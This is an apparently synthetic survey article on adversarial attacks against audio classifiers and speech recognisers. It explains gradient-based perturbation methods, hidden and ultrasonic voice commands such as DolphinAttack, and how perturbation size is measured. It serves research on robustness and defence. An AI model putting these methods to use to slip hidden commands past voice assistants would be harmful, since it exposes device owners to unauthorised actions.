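# Adversarial attacks on audio classifiers and speech recognisers before audio-language models

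## How machines turn sound into labels and words, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person perceives little or no relevant change. Researchers first studied such inputs mainly in image recognition and then applied the idea to sound. For example, a person may hear a remark about the weather in a recording that a speech recogniser transcribes as an order to open a door.

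The audio research covers several kinds of system. A sound classifier names what a clip contains, such as a siren or a musical genre. A speaker recogniser identifies who is talking or checks whether the speaker is who they claim to be. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks, lists home assistants, telephone surveillance and conference transcription among the uses of speech and speaker systems. All these systems begin with much the same signal processing, which readers need to know to understand some of the attacks.

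### From a waveform to features

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, which is common for speech, one second of sound becomes 16,000 numbers. If each sample is stored in 16 bits, it is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. This list of samples is the x that an attacker alters. The format limits the attacker slightly, because a change of less than half a unit disappears when software rounds the samples to whole numbers, and no sample can go outside the range.

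A speech system usually removes stretches without speech and filters out high frequencies. It then cuts the samples into short overlapping frames, because speech changes too fast to analyse a whole second at once. CMU Sphinx, the open-source recogniser that Carlini, Mishra and colleagues attacked in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), takes 410 samples per frame (25.6 milliseconds) and starts a new frame every 160 samples. One second of audio gives 98 full frames, and each shares 250 samples with the next.

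A discrete Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency a frame contains:

$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}s_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here $s_n$ is the n-th of the frame's N samples, and the magnitude $|X_k|$ is the strength of the sound at $16{,}000\,k/N$ Hz. A frame of 410 samples gives 206 frequencies, about 39 Hz apart, from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Most systems keep the magnitudes and discard the phases.

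Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. The mel scale imitates this by converting a frequency f in Hz into

$$m=2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

so that 1,000 Hz lies at 1,000 mel but 8,000 Hz only at about 2,840. A bank of filters, evenly spaced on the mel scale, adds up the energy in a few dozen bands. A logarithm follows, since perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity. Many networks take these log-mel values directly. Other systems apply one more step, a discrete cosine transform that summarises the shape of each frame's spectrum in a few coefficients, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients or MFCCs. Sphinx keeps 13 per frame, which brings 16,000 samples down to 1,274 numbers. (It then adds their rates of change over time, for 39 per frame.)

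Many different waveforms therefore produce nearly the same features, and some of them sound nothing alike to a person. The steps are also smooth enough that software can use calculus to work out how a tiny change in any one of the 16,000 samples would shift the features and, through them, the network's output.

### One label or a sentence

A classifier's network outputs one list of probabilities for the whole clip, and the system reports the label with the highest probability. Speaker identification works the same way. A speech recogniser cannot list every possible sentence and assign each a probability, so it needs a further stage called decoding.

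In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe how DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, turns sound into text. They attacked Mozilla's version. DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 frames and, for each frame, outputs probabilities for 28 symbols: the letters a to z, a space and a special blank. This allows 28⁵⁰ possible strings of symbols per second, a 73-digit number. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in every frame. Beam search keeps several partial strings as it goes and picks the text with the highest total probability, so the most likely symbol in a frame may not appear in the transcript.

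The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a reference text. If the reference is "turn on the kitchen light" and the output is "turn off the kitchen lights", two of five words are wrong and the WER is 40%. The WER can exceed 100% when the recogniser inserts many words.

### Three recogniser designs

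Hybrid systems combine a neural network with a hidden Markov model (HMM). For each frame, the network estimates how well the sound fits each of many small pieces of phonemes, the distinct units of sound in a language. The HMM models the order of these pieces as a chain of states, with probabilities for staying in a state or moving to the next, so a drawn-out vowel occupies its state for more frames. A pronunciation lexicon lists the phonemes of each word, a language model scores which words tend to follow which, and the decoder searches for the word sequence with the best combined score. The older form, which Sphinx uses, has a Gaussian mixture model (a weighted sum of bell curves over the feature values) instead of the neural network. The main toolkit for HMM systems is Kaldi, which requires considerable expertise according to *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*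 (2025).

Some non-neural versions are still in use, though Abdullah and colleagues expected them to disappear eventually. The Montreal Forced Aligner, the most widely used tool for finding where each word and phoneme begins in a recording, still runs on Gaussian mixtures and HMMs adapted from Kaldi (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026, *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*). Hybrids of HMMs and neural networks are still used where transcribed speech is scarce. Klejch, Lamb and Bell (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Building ASR Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained one for Scottish Gaelic that reached an average WER of 12.8%, against 19.0% for their best fine-tuned version of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser. The comparison may slightly favour the hybrid, because they adapted Whisper through a small set of added weights and thought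 that retraining the whole model might work better.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method behind DeepSpeech, needs neither an HMM nor a lexicon. The network gives a probability for every character, and for a blank symbol, in every frame. A fixed rule turns a string of frame symbols into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. With the blank written as a hyphen, "hhe-ll-loo" becomes "hello", and the blank between the l's preserves the double letter. The probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all frame strings that the rule turns into it. Training raises that sum for the correct phrase by lowering a quantity called the CTC loss, which attackers later used in their attacks.

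An attention-based encoder-decoder outputs text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than producing an output for each frame. Its encoder converts the clip into a sequence of vectors. For each token, its decoder computes new weights over these vectors, so that some stretches of the recording count more than others, and it also uses the tokens it has already produced. One wrong token early on can therefore change everything after it. Attackers first encountered this design in recognisers built with Lingvo, Google's toolkit for sequence models, and later in Whisper.

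The last two designs dominate current recognisers. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public comparison that, on 27 March 2026, counted 32 open models with encoder-decoder transformer decoders, 26 with CTC, 8 with transducers, which are related to CTC, and 12 with a large language model as the decoder. Some models are counted twice, and no HMM hybrids are listed. CTC remains in use because it is fast. The most accurate CTC model ranks 34th for accuracy on short English clips, but it processes audio about five times as fast as the most accurate system overall. New models still adopt CTC. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), for example, does so by placing a single linear layer on top of a pretrained speech encoder. DeepSpeech has lasted less well than CTC, and Mozilla is not among the 26 organisations on the leaderboard. Old results against DeepSpeech therefore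 concern a system that few would now choose, although its design is still in use.

### The definition, and what an attacker wants and knows

Let f stand for the complete model, decoder included, x for the original recording and y for its correct output. The attacker adds a signal δ, the perturbation, and hands over x + δ. The result is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad D(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

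where D is some measure of the perturbation's size or audibility and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit that the attacker must respect. The inequality on the right stands in for the requirement that a person notice little or no relevant change. It is only a proxy, and whether it is a good one is a question about listeners.

The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. In a targeted attack, the output must be one the attacker chose in advance, so $f(x+\delta)=t$ for some t other than y. An untargeted attack may be enough against a speaker recogniser, for instance if the attacker wants to avoid identification. It is often of little use against a transcription system because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, turning "sentence" into "sentense" does not help anybody. Some targets are also harder to reach than others. Abdullah and colleagues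 suggest that pushing a recording of "lock" to "clock" may be easier than pushing it to "open".

Untargeted and targeted attacks on transcription are scored differently. In an untargeted attack, a high WER against the original text means that the attack did damage. In a targeted attack, WER is measured against the target text, and a low WER is good for the attacker. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the goal, which for targeted transcription normally means an exact match. If the target is "open the front door" and the recogniser returns "open the back door", the WER against the target is only 25%, but the attempt still counts as a failure.

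The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the goal. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send recordings and see the output, or cannot do even that. Abdullah and colleagues classify access more finely, by which of five things the attacker knows: the task, the preprocessing, the feature extraction, the network and the decoder. They use "grey-box" for partial knowledge and "no-box" for an attacker who knows none of the five, such as a caller trying to defeat a telephone surveillance system. They also distinguish models that return all their probabilities from those that return only the winning label. Probabilities are far more useful to an attacker because they show whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same.

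### Computing a perturbation from a gradient

To train a network, a developer defines a loss J that measures how wrong the output is, computes its gradient with respect to the weights θ, and shifts the weights so that J falls. An attacker with white-box access leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

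$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Each sample moves by ε, up if that raises the loss and down otherwise. If the loss is nearly linear over that distance, this raises it the most of any perturbation that changes no sample by more than ε. The increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

That sum is why a very small ε can be enough. Suppose the gradient has the same size g at all 16,000 samples of a one-second clip. Each of the attacker's changes raises the loss by εg, so together they raise it by 16,000εg. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically shifting the loss by only √16,000 times εg, about 126 times less. In the original experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

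Real networks are not straight lines, and a single large step soon stops paying. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of around 63 to 69% for the one-step method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, across values of ε from 2 to 32. Sixteen times the budget bought almost nothing. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each. In the notation of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the iterated method starts from $x'_0=x$ and repeats

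$$x'_{i+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big\{x'_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(x'_i,y)\big)\big\}$$

with a step size α smaller than ε. The clipping operator pulls every value back within ε of the original and within the range of the file format. For images that range is 0 to 255. For a sample z at position j of a 16-bit recording, the same rule becomes

$$\operatorname{Clip}_{\varepsilon}(z_j)=\min\{32767,\;x_j+\varepsilon,\;\max\{-32768,\;x_j-\varepsilon,\;z_j\}\}$$

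For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label t and changes the plus sign before α to a minus, so that each step lowers the loss for t. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives this form, with the label the model rates least likely as the target. Later papers mostly call the loop projected gradient descent and often start it from a random point. The 2017 survey also mentions that one-step perturbations survived being photographed but iterated ones did not, so a perturbation that exploits a model more precisely can be easier to destroy before it reaches the model.

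### Four cases

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues played ordinary spoken commands to two phones in a conference room, over recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a classroom. The commands were 15 decibels louder than the noise, and the phones interpreted 85% of them correctly. The failures were not adversarial examples, because nobody had shaped the noise to cause an error and anyone in the room could hear it. The distinction matters because, as the factor of 126 shows, a recogniser can cope with a lot of random noise and still fail on much less noise when somebody has chosen its direction.

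The same team also produced commands that sound like noise, building on *Cocaine Noodles*, an earlier paper on whether audio can be speech to a machine but noise to a person. In the black-box version, they reduced a spoken command to MFCCs and rebuilt a waveform from those coefficients with added noise. This removes much of what people rely on and recognisers ignore. The phones correctly interpreted 95% of the mangled "OK Google" recordings, while paid listeners understood 22%. The method was less successful with "call 911", where listeners understood 94% of the mangled recordings and the phones only 40%.

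The white-box version, against Sphinx, built its audio from scratch instead of altering a recording. The team worked out which HMM states the target phrase needs, then used gradient descent to build a waveform, frame by frame, that passes through them. They allowed about four frames per phoneme, where normal speech might have a dozen. One command took 32 hours to compute. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 playings over a loudspeaker, while only one of 377 human transcriptions of such commands captured the meaning.

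Neither version fits the definition. The machine's output for the mangled command is correct, but a person can no longer understand the audio. The synthetic command has no original x for a listener to compare it with. Carlini and Wagner also exclude such commands, and compare them to the meaningless pictures that image networks label with high confidence. Abdullah and colleagues use the term more broadly, counting noisy and inaudible audio as adversarial alongside audio that sounds clean. The method certainly belongs to the same family, since it uses gradient descent on the input, and because Sphinx uses Gaussian mixtures, the weakness is not limited to neural networks. The constraint is different, because an attacker who may play a loud burst of static has a much easier job than one who must keep a recording sounding the same.

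Ultrasonic commands are harder to place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, shifted a voice command m(t) up to a carrier frequency $f_c$ beyond human hearing and transmitted

$$s_{in}(t)=\big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

A perfect microphone circuit would pass this on unchanged, and a filter would then remove it. Real microphones are slightly non-linear, and the team modelled the output as $A\,s_{in}+B\,s_{in}^2$. Squaring the signal creates a component at twice the carrier frequency, which the filter removes, and a low-frequency remainder:

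$$\frac{B}{2}+B\,m(t)+\frac{B}{2}\,m(t)^2$$

The middle term is the command, now at audible frequencies inside the device. The last term is distortion, which is evidently not enough to prevent recognition. For a voice that spans 6 kHz, the carrier must be above 26 kHz to keep the whole transmission inaudible.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated attacks on seven recognisers across 16 types of device, counting an attack as successful only if the recognised text matched the command completely. Range depended heavily on the hardware. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 cm, but an iPhone 6 Plus could only be woken, and only from 2 cm. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a parallel project, reported 100% success with an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% with an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

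In DolphinAttack, a phone carries out an ultrasonic command that someone standing next to it can't hear. By the usual convention, f is the model and x is the digital recording, so this is not an adversarial example, because the recording contains an intelligible command and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) accordingly treats DolphinAttack as the injection of a signal through a sensor. The attack would fit the definition if f included the microphone and x were the quiet air of the room, since the ultrasonic signal would then be an imperceptible perturbation with a targeted effect. A practical reason for the usual convention is that a microphone that rejected ultrasound would stop the attack without any change to the model, while a model hardened against small perturbations would still transcribe the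 command.

The standard adversarial example is a recording of ordinary speech with a small perturbation added. Carlini and Wagner took recordings of people talking, added a quiet signal computed from DeepSpeech's gradients, and made DeepSpeech output exactly the phrases they had chosen. This meets three of the conditions for an adversarial example: an original recording, a deliberate change and a wrong output. The fourth is that a person should notice little or nothing. As evidence for this, they reported the level of the added signal relative to the speech, which they conceded might not be a perfect measure, and invited readers to listen to the samples.

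## Numerical limits on the size of a perturbation

The definition of an adversarial example sets a limit on D(δ), the size of the perturbation, but does not specify how to measure it. Papers on audio mostly use four measures: the largest change to any sample, the Euclidean norm, the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak, and the signal-to-noise ratio. Software can compute each from x and δ without a listener, so an attack can check the perturbation against the limit after every step.

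### The four measures

The maximum norm is the largest change to any single sample:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ε in the fast gradient sign method and the clipping rule limits how much any single sample can change. This limit does not depend on how many samples change, which frequencies the change contains or how loud the recording is.

The Euclidean norm combines the changes to all samples:

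$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The L2 norm of a perturbation grows with the square root of the clip's length, so ten seconds of steady hiss has a norm 3.2 times as large as one second of the same hiss. Dividing the norm by √N, where N is the number of samples, removes this effect and gives the root-mean-square (RMS) value. Neither measure depends on how the energy is spread over time, so one loud click can have the same value as a faint hiss.

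The relative peak level, which Carlini and Wagner used, brings in the loudness of the recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

The published formula omits the absolute values, but they are needed because a negative sample has no real logarithm. On this scale, a factor of 10 in amplitude is 20 decibels and a factor of 2 is about 6. The value is negative whenever the perturbation's peak is lower than the recording's. The measure uses only the largest sample in each signal, so one cough near the microphone makes the perturbation look quieter for the whole clip.

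The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the two signals and uses every sample:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

A higher SNR means a smaller perturbation. Both sums cover the whole clip, so the ratio does not depend on whether the perturbation occurs during speech or a pause, or on whether its frequencies are near those of the speech.

Suppose a one-second clip of speech peaks at 8,000 steps of the 16-bit scale and has an RMS value of 1,000. If an attacker moves every sample up or down by 100, the maximum norm is 100, the Euclidean norm is about 12,650, dBx(δ) is about −38 dB and the SNR is 20 dB. If the attacker changes only 1% of the samples by 100, the maximum norm and dBx(δ) stay the same, but the Euclidean norm falls to about 1,265 and the SNR rises to 40 dB.

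A fixed limit also allows a perturbation that is louder relative to the speech in a quiet recording than in a loud one. One hundredth of full scale is about 328 steps, which is about −28 dB relative to a clip that peaks at 8,000 steps. Relative to a clip that peaks at 800, it is about −8 dB, or 41% of the peak.

*Dompteur* (2021), a paper on a defence, uses a variant that deals with part of the timing problem. *Dompteur* cuts the clip into K short segments, computes an SNR in decibels for each, and averages them:

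$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{seg}}=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_1+\mathrm{SNR}_2+\dots+\mathrm{SNR}_K}{K}$$

If a clip is half speech, with an RMS value of 1,000, and half pause, with an RMS value of 20, adding a perturbation with an RMS value of 20 throughout gives an ordinary SNR of 31 dB, because the speech supplies nearly all the power. The segmental SNR is 17 dB, the average of 34 dB in the speech and 0 dB in the pause. Segmental SNR still ignores frequency, and it is undefined if any segment is completely silent. *Dompteur* treats it as only an approximation of the noise that people perceive.

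### Why figures from different papers often cannot be compared

Some software stores samples as 16-bit whole numbers and some as fractions between −1 and 1. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) requires values between 0 and 1. A limit of 0.01 is 328 16-bit steps on the −1 to 1 scale, but about 655 if the whole 16-bit range has to fit between 0 and 1. Ratios such as SNR normally don't depend on the scale. However, Abdoli and colleagues minimise what they call the sound pressure level, defined as 20 log₁₀ of the perturbation's RMS value, which isn't measured relative to the original recording. A perturbation with an RMS value of 100 steps would measure 40 dB in whole numbers, −50 dB on the −1 to 1 scale and −56 dB on the 0 to 1 scale. True sound pressure level refers to pressure in the air and can't be calculated from the file alone, because it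 depends on the volume control.

A perturbation that stays within a limit for a whole clip can still exceed it in the silent passages. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) added the same perturbation to many one-second recordings of a spoken command. By the usual measure, it was below −32 dB, a level they found earlier papers had treated as acceptable, in at least 89% of the clips for every class that contained speech. They then separated the stretch that holds 95% of a clip's energy from the background around it, and compared average sample sizes as well as peaks. By the averages, the perturbation was above −32 dB in most backgrounds and above −20 dB in about half. One clip on the paper's web page scores −35 dB by the usual measure and −8 dB in its background. Part of that gap may come from replacing peaks with averages, but the perturbation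 is certainly more exposed where there is no speech.

Clip length also affects SNR when an attack alters only part of the clip. *CommanderSong* (2018), which hid commands in music, used samples of about 20 seconds in its listening test, with the command in only four or five seconds in the middle. If such a song is equally loud throughout, the SNR over the whole sample is 6 or 7 dB higher than over the altered part. A longer introduction would raise the SNR further without changing the perturbation.

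Averaging over successes only can also make a better attack look worse. Suppose that one attack succeeds on 50 easy recordings at −40 dB and fails on 50 hard ones, while another matches it on the easy recordings and also succeeds on the hard ones at −20 dB. The second attack's average is −30 dB, which looks 10 dB worse than the first's. A mean also hides the spread. Carlini and Wagner's mean was −31 dB, but 95% of their values lay between −15 and −45 dB, so the perturbation's peak ranged from about 18% to 0.6% of the speech peak.

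Even figures within one paper may be inconsistent. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) give an SNR of 41.81 dB for the DeepFool attack "across the five models". Their figures for the individual models average 50.0 dB, and 41.81 dB is the figure for just one of them.

A small perturbation has a large positive SNR but a large negative dBx(δ). *Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) uses 10 times the logarithm of an intensity ratio with the original in the denominator, so its decibels are also negative for quiet distortion, but they measure power, whereas dBx(δ) measures peaks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) measures decibels from an estimated threshold of hearing. Its 20 dB setting lets the perturbation exceed that threshold by up to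 20 dB, which is unrelated to an SNR of 20 dB. The paper also defines the margin as threshold minus perturbation, which makes an audible excess negative, but computes its score for audible noise from the positive values.

### Converting between measures

Multiplying a fraction on the −1 to 1 scale by 32,768 converts it to 16-bit steps. Converting a maximum norm to dBx(δ) requires the recording's peak and the assumption that the perturbation reaches its limit. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) gives both measures for the same test recordings. Limits of 100, 200 and 400 steps correspond to mean levels of −41.86, −35.84 and −29.82 dB, a rise of 6 dB per doubling, as the formula requires. These figures imply that the recordings typically peaked at about 12,400 steps. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech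 Recognition* (2019), which concerns recognisers that also use video of the speaker's lips, gives −19.26 dB for a limit of 1,024 steps, implying a typical peak of about 9,400.

dBx(δ) and SNR can be converted into each other if one knows how far each signal's peak rises above its RMS value. Engineers call this the crest factor. With C for the crest factor in decibels,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=-\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)-C_x+C_\delta$$

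In the example above, the speech has a crest factor of 18 dB. If every sample changes by 100, the perturbation's crest factor is 0 dB and the SNR is 38 − 18 + 0 = 20 dB. If only 1% of samples change by 100, the perturbation's crest factor is 20 dB and the SNR is 38 − 18 + 20 = 40 dB. Papers rarely report $C_\delta$, but it cannot be negative, so a known peak still gives a minimum SNR, which is 20 dB here. The maximum is 62 dB, when only one of the 16,000 samples changes by 100.

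Readers need the clip's length to interpret a limit on a perturbation's Euclidean norm. Vadillo and Santana limited the norm to 0.1 for one-second clips sampled at 16 kHz. This limit only makes sense if samples are scaled from −1 to 1, where it corresponds to an RMS value of about 26 steps of 16-bit audio. Over ten seconds, the same limit would allow an RMS value of only about 8 steps.

| Work | Limit or reported size | Equivalent |
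|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | dBx(δ), mean −31 dB | peak of about 225 steps if the speech peaks at 8,000 |
| Neekhara and colleagues | maximum norm of 100 to 400 steps | mean dBx(δ) of −42 to −30 dB |
| *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* | maximum norm of 1,024 steps | dBx(δ) of −19 dB |
| Vadillo and Santana | Euclidean norm of 0.1 over one second | RMS value of up to about 26 steps |
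| Subramanian and colleagues | SNR of 20 to 46 dB, untargeted attacks | RMS value of 1/10 to 1/200 of the recording's |
| Abdoli and colleagues | RMS level in dB, no reference | SNR, if the recording's RMS level on the same scale is known |
| Schönherr and colleagues | 0 to 50 dB above a hearing threshold | none |

Converting a reported SNR to 16-bit steps can also expose a problem with it. Subramanian and colleagues report average SNRs between 93 and 109 dB for targeted attacks with one method. In a loud clip with an RMS value of 10,000 steps, even 93 dB leaves a perturbation of 0.22 of a step, which is less than the error of about 0.29 that rounding to 16 bits introduces. Such a perturbation would be unlikely to survive being saved as an ordinary audio file. The same method's untargeted attacks reached only about 46 to 56 dB, which is also strange because untargeted attacks should be easier.

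Secondhand figures need the same care. *WaveGuard* (2021), another paper on defences, gives the maximum as 100 steps for Carlini and Wagner and 400 for Qin, Carlini and colleagues' *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). At the typical peak of Neekhara and colleagues' recordings, which came from the same speech collection that Carlini and Wagner used, a mean of −31 dB corresponds to about 350 steps. Qin and colleagues add their 400 steps to a limit already found for each clip, and they remove the maximum norm in the attack they designed to be imperceptible.

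### Whether a small norm makes a sound inaudible

Carlini and Wagner took the maximum norm from image research, and wrote that a perturbation will be imperceptible as long as it is small enough. That is true, since anything becomes inaudible if it is quiet enough, but it doesn't say how quiet, or whether an attack can still work at that level. To get from a particular norm to an inaudible perturbation, one has to accept each step of this argument:

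1. The attack keeps the norm of δ below the limit.
2. A perturbation below that limit is quiet compared with the recording.
3. A sound that is quiet compared with the recording is hidden by it.
4. A listener does not notice a hidden sound.

Software guarantees that the norm stays below the limit. As the clip that peaks at 800 shows, a perturbation within that limit may not be quiet compared with the recording, but an attacker can account for this by using dBx(δ) or SNR instead. The argument fails at step 3 because loud speech hides a quieter sound only at about the same time and at nearby frequencies, which is the idea behind masking thresholds. Loud speech raises a clip's peak and average power, but it cannot hide a hiss in a pause two seconds later. Limiting the maximum norm makes this worse because, as Qin and colleagues point out, it tends to spread a little noise evenly through the whole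 recording.

The usual illustration of −31 dB has the same flaw. Carlini and Wagner compare it to the difference between a person talking and the ambient noise in a quiet room, and Neekhara and colleagues and *WaveGuard* repeat the comparison. But people can hear that noise whenever the talking stops.

Limits from image research are also large when applied to sound. The smallest limit in the ImageNet results described earlier was 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The same fraction of the 16-bit audio range is 514 steps, and *WaveGuard* describes a distortion of 500 as fairly perceptible. According to Qin and colleagues, adversarial images can be so close to the original that their 8-bit brightness values do not change, while listeners can easily hear typical targeted perturbations of speech.

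The argument fails more badly when the attack needs a larger perturbation. Vadillo and Santana judged the results "undoubtedly imperceptible" when they computed a separate perturbation for each recording to fool a small single-word classifier. They turned to perturbations that work on many recordings because those need more distortion, and listeners noticed them in the quieter clips even though dBx(δ) was acceptable. A low norm is therefore much better evidence that a perturbation is inaudible when the attack is on a classifier and needs almost no change than when it makes a recogniser output a whole sentence at −31 dB.

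A large norm doesn't necessarily mean that people will hear the perturbation, either. In the final stage of their imperceptible attack, Qin and colleagues let individual samples change by any amount as long as the perturbation stays below the masking threshold, and listeners noticed it less often than Carlini and Wagner's. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) notes that closeness in norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look the same, and that it is unknown how well the common audio measures match human hearing. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compares objective measures with people's ratings of altered music and argues for a model closer to human perception.

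## Attacks on classifiers of sounds, music and speakers

Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) made the earliest gradient-based attacks on music classifiers in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*. They used adversarial examples to test whether networks that sort recordings by genre had learned anything about music, not to study security. Later studies attacked classifiers of instruments, everyday sounds and voices, where errors can matter more because a surveillance system might miss an explosion or a voice lock might open for a stranger.

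### Genre classifiers and musical content

Kereliuk and colleagues trained networks on GTZAN, which has 100 excerpts of 30 seconds in each of ten genres, and the Latin Music Database, which has 3,229 tracks in ten genres. Their simpler network processed one frame of 46 milliseconds at a time, as 513 frequency magnitudes. Their convolutional network, which slides filters over the spectrogram, processed 100 frames together, or about 2.35 seconds. The filters in its first layer spanned 400 frequencies but only four frames, because many sounds have harmonics spread over much of the audible range. To label a whole clip, they averaged the network's probabilities over time and chose the genre with the highest average. For the simpler network on GTZAN, they instead fed its internal values to a second classifier, a random forest, which chose the genre.

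For each clip, the team drew a target genre at random and changed the magnitudes step by step to raise the network's probability for that genre. They stopped when the average probability reached 90% or after 100 steps. They kept the SNR of the magnitudes, not of the waveform, at or above 15 dB, which limited the perturbation's norm to 18% of the original's. Since one target in ten was the correct genre, a perfect attack would leave the accuracy at 10%. On GTZAN, the attack reduced accuracy from 49% to about chance at a mean SNR of 23 dB, although it did not take the random forest into account. It was less effective against the convolutional network on the Latin music, where accuracy fell from 63% to 41% at about 16 dB.

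The team also took ten recordings with a horse theme and tried to make the GTZAN system classify each one as each of the ten genres in turn. They succeeded in all but one case. The system classified the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses" as classical, disco and reggae, among others. The mean SNR was 34.5 dB when they required a confidence of at least 50%, and 26.8 dB when they required 90%. They could hear the perturbations, but the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments were unchanged.

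Kereliuk and colleagues argued that a genre classifier can be a "horse", with a high score that comes from something other than musical content. The term refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his audience's involuntary cues.

The adversarial examples alone are weak evidence for this, because thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way could also overturn the decisions of a network that relied partly on rhythm and instrumentation. A test without an attacker gives better evidence. When the team removed faulty and duplicate files from GTZAN and made sure that no artist appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, the accuracy of one system fell from 81% to 49%. All 100 pop excerpts in GTZAN come from four artists, so a network can score well on pop by recognising those artists. On this revised version of GTZAN, a simple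 classifier based on MFCCs and how often the waveform crosses zero did better than all but one of the systems, though it did much worse than the networks on the Latin music.

The altered recordings differed from the originals mainly at high frequencies, which suggests that the networks were using frequencies that carry little of what a listener would use to name a genre. The networks' preprocessing may explain this. It divided each frequency's magnitude by its standard deviation over the training data, so a small absolute change at a usually quiet frequency became a large change in the network's input.

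### Why an altered spectrogram may not be a sound

Perturbing the spectrogram is convenient because most classifiers take one as input, and attacks from image research work on it almost unchanged. However, a perturbed spectrogram may not correspond to any sound. Kereliuk and colleagues used frames of 1,024 samples that start 512 samples apart, so each frame shares half its samples with the frame before it and half with the frame after. If an attacker changes one frame but not its neighbours, generally no waveform fits all three. The spectrogram also lacks the phases, which are needed to rebuild a waveform.

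After each gradient step, the team therefore combined the altered magnitudes $\hat X$ with the phases Φ of the original recording, converted the result to a waveform, and computed the spectrogram of that waveform:

$$\hat X\;\longrightarrow\;\Big|\,\mathcal F\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(\hat X\,e^{j\Phi})\big)\Big|$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the frame-by-frame Fourier transform, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ joins the overlapping frames into one signal. Where neighbouring frames don't match, $\mathcal F^{-1}$ averages them, which can undo part of the gradient step's effect. This reconstruction is one round of the Griffin-Lim algorithm, a standard way to rebuild sound from magnitudes that normally takes many rounds.

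Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a GTZAN classifier's spectrograms as if they were images and rebuilt the waveforms only afterwards, using the original phases. They then gave the waveforms to a different network that takes raw samples. The iterated attack reduced the spectrogram classifier's accuracy from 75.8% to 11.6%. It reduced the raw-sample network's accuracy from 78.0% to 33.4%, and the one-step attack reduced it to 27.9%. The raw-sample network scored 78.3% on recordings rebuilt without an attack, so the rebuilding itself did not cause the drop.

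The experiment shows that a perturbation computed on a spectrogram can still degrade a network's performance after conversion to sound, even if that network takes a different kind of input. But the perturbations were large, with an average SNR of 14.6 dB for the one-step attack and 20.2 dB for the iterated one, and the four people who compared the recordings heard a difference in every pair. The experiment did not test random noise at the same levels, so it is unclear how much of the drop in performance was due to the perturbations' direction. The one-step perturbations were louder, which could by itself explain why they worked better on the second network.

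Mel spectrograms are harder to turn back into sound because the mel filters merge neighbouring frequencies. Koerich and colleagues had to estimate the phases, and even without an attack the rebuilt recordings had an SNR of only 8.7 dB relative to the originals. They report an SNR of 43 to 44 dB for attacks on mel spectrograms, but they measured it against the rebuilt recordings, so it leaves out most of the noise, as they acknowledge.

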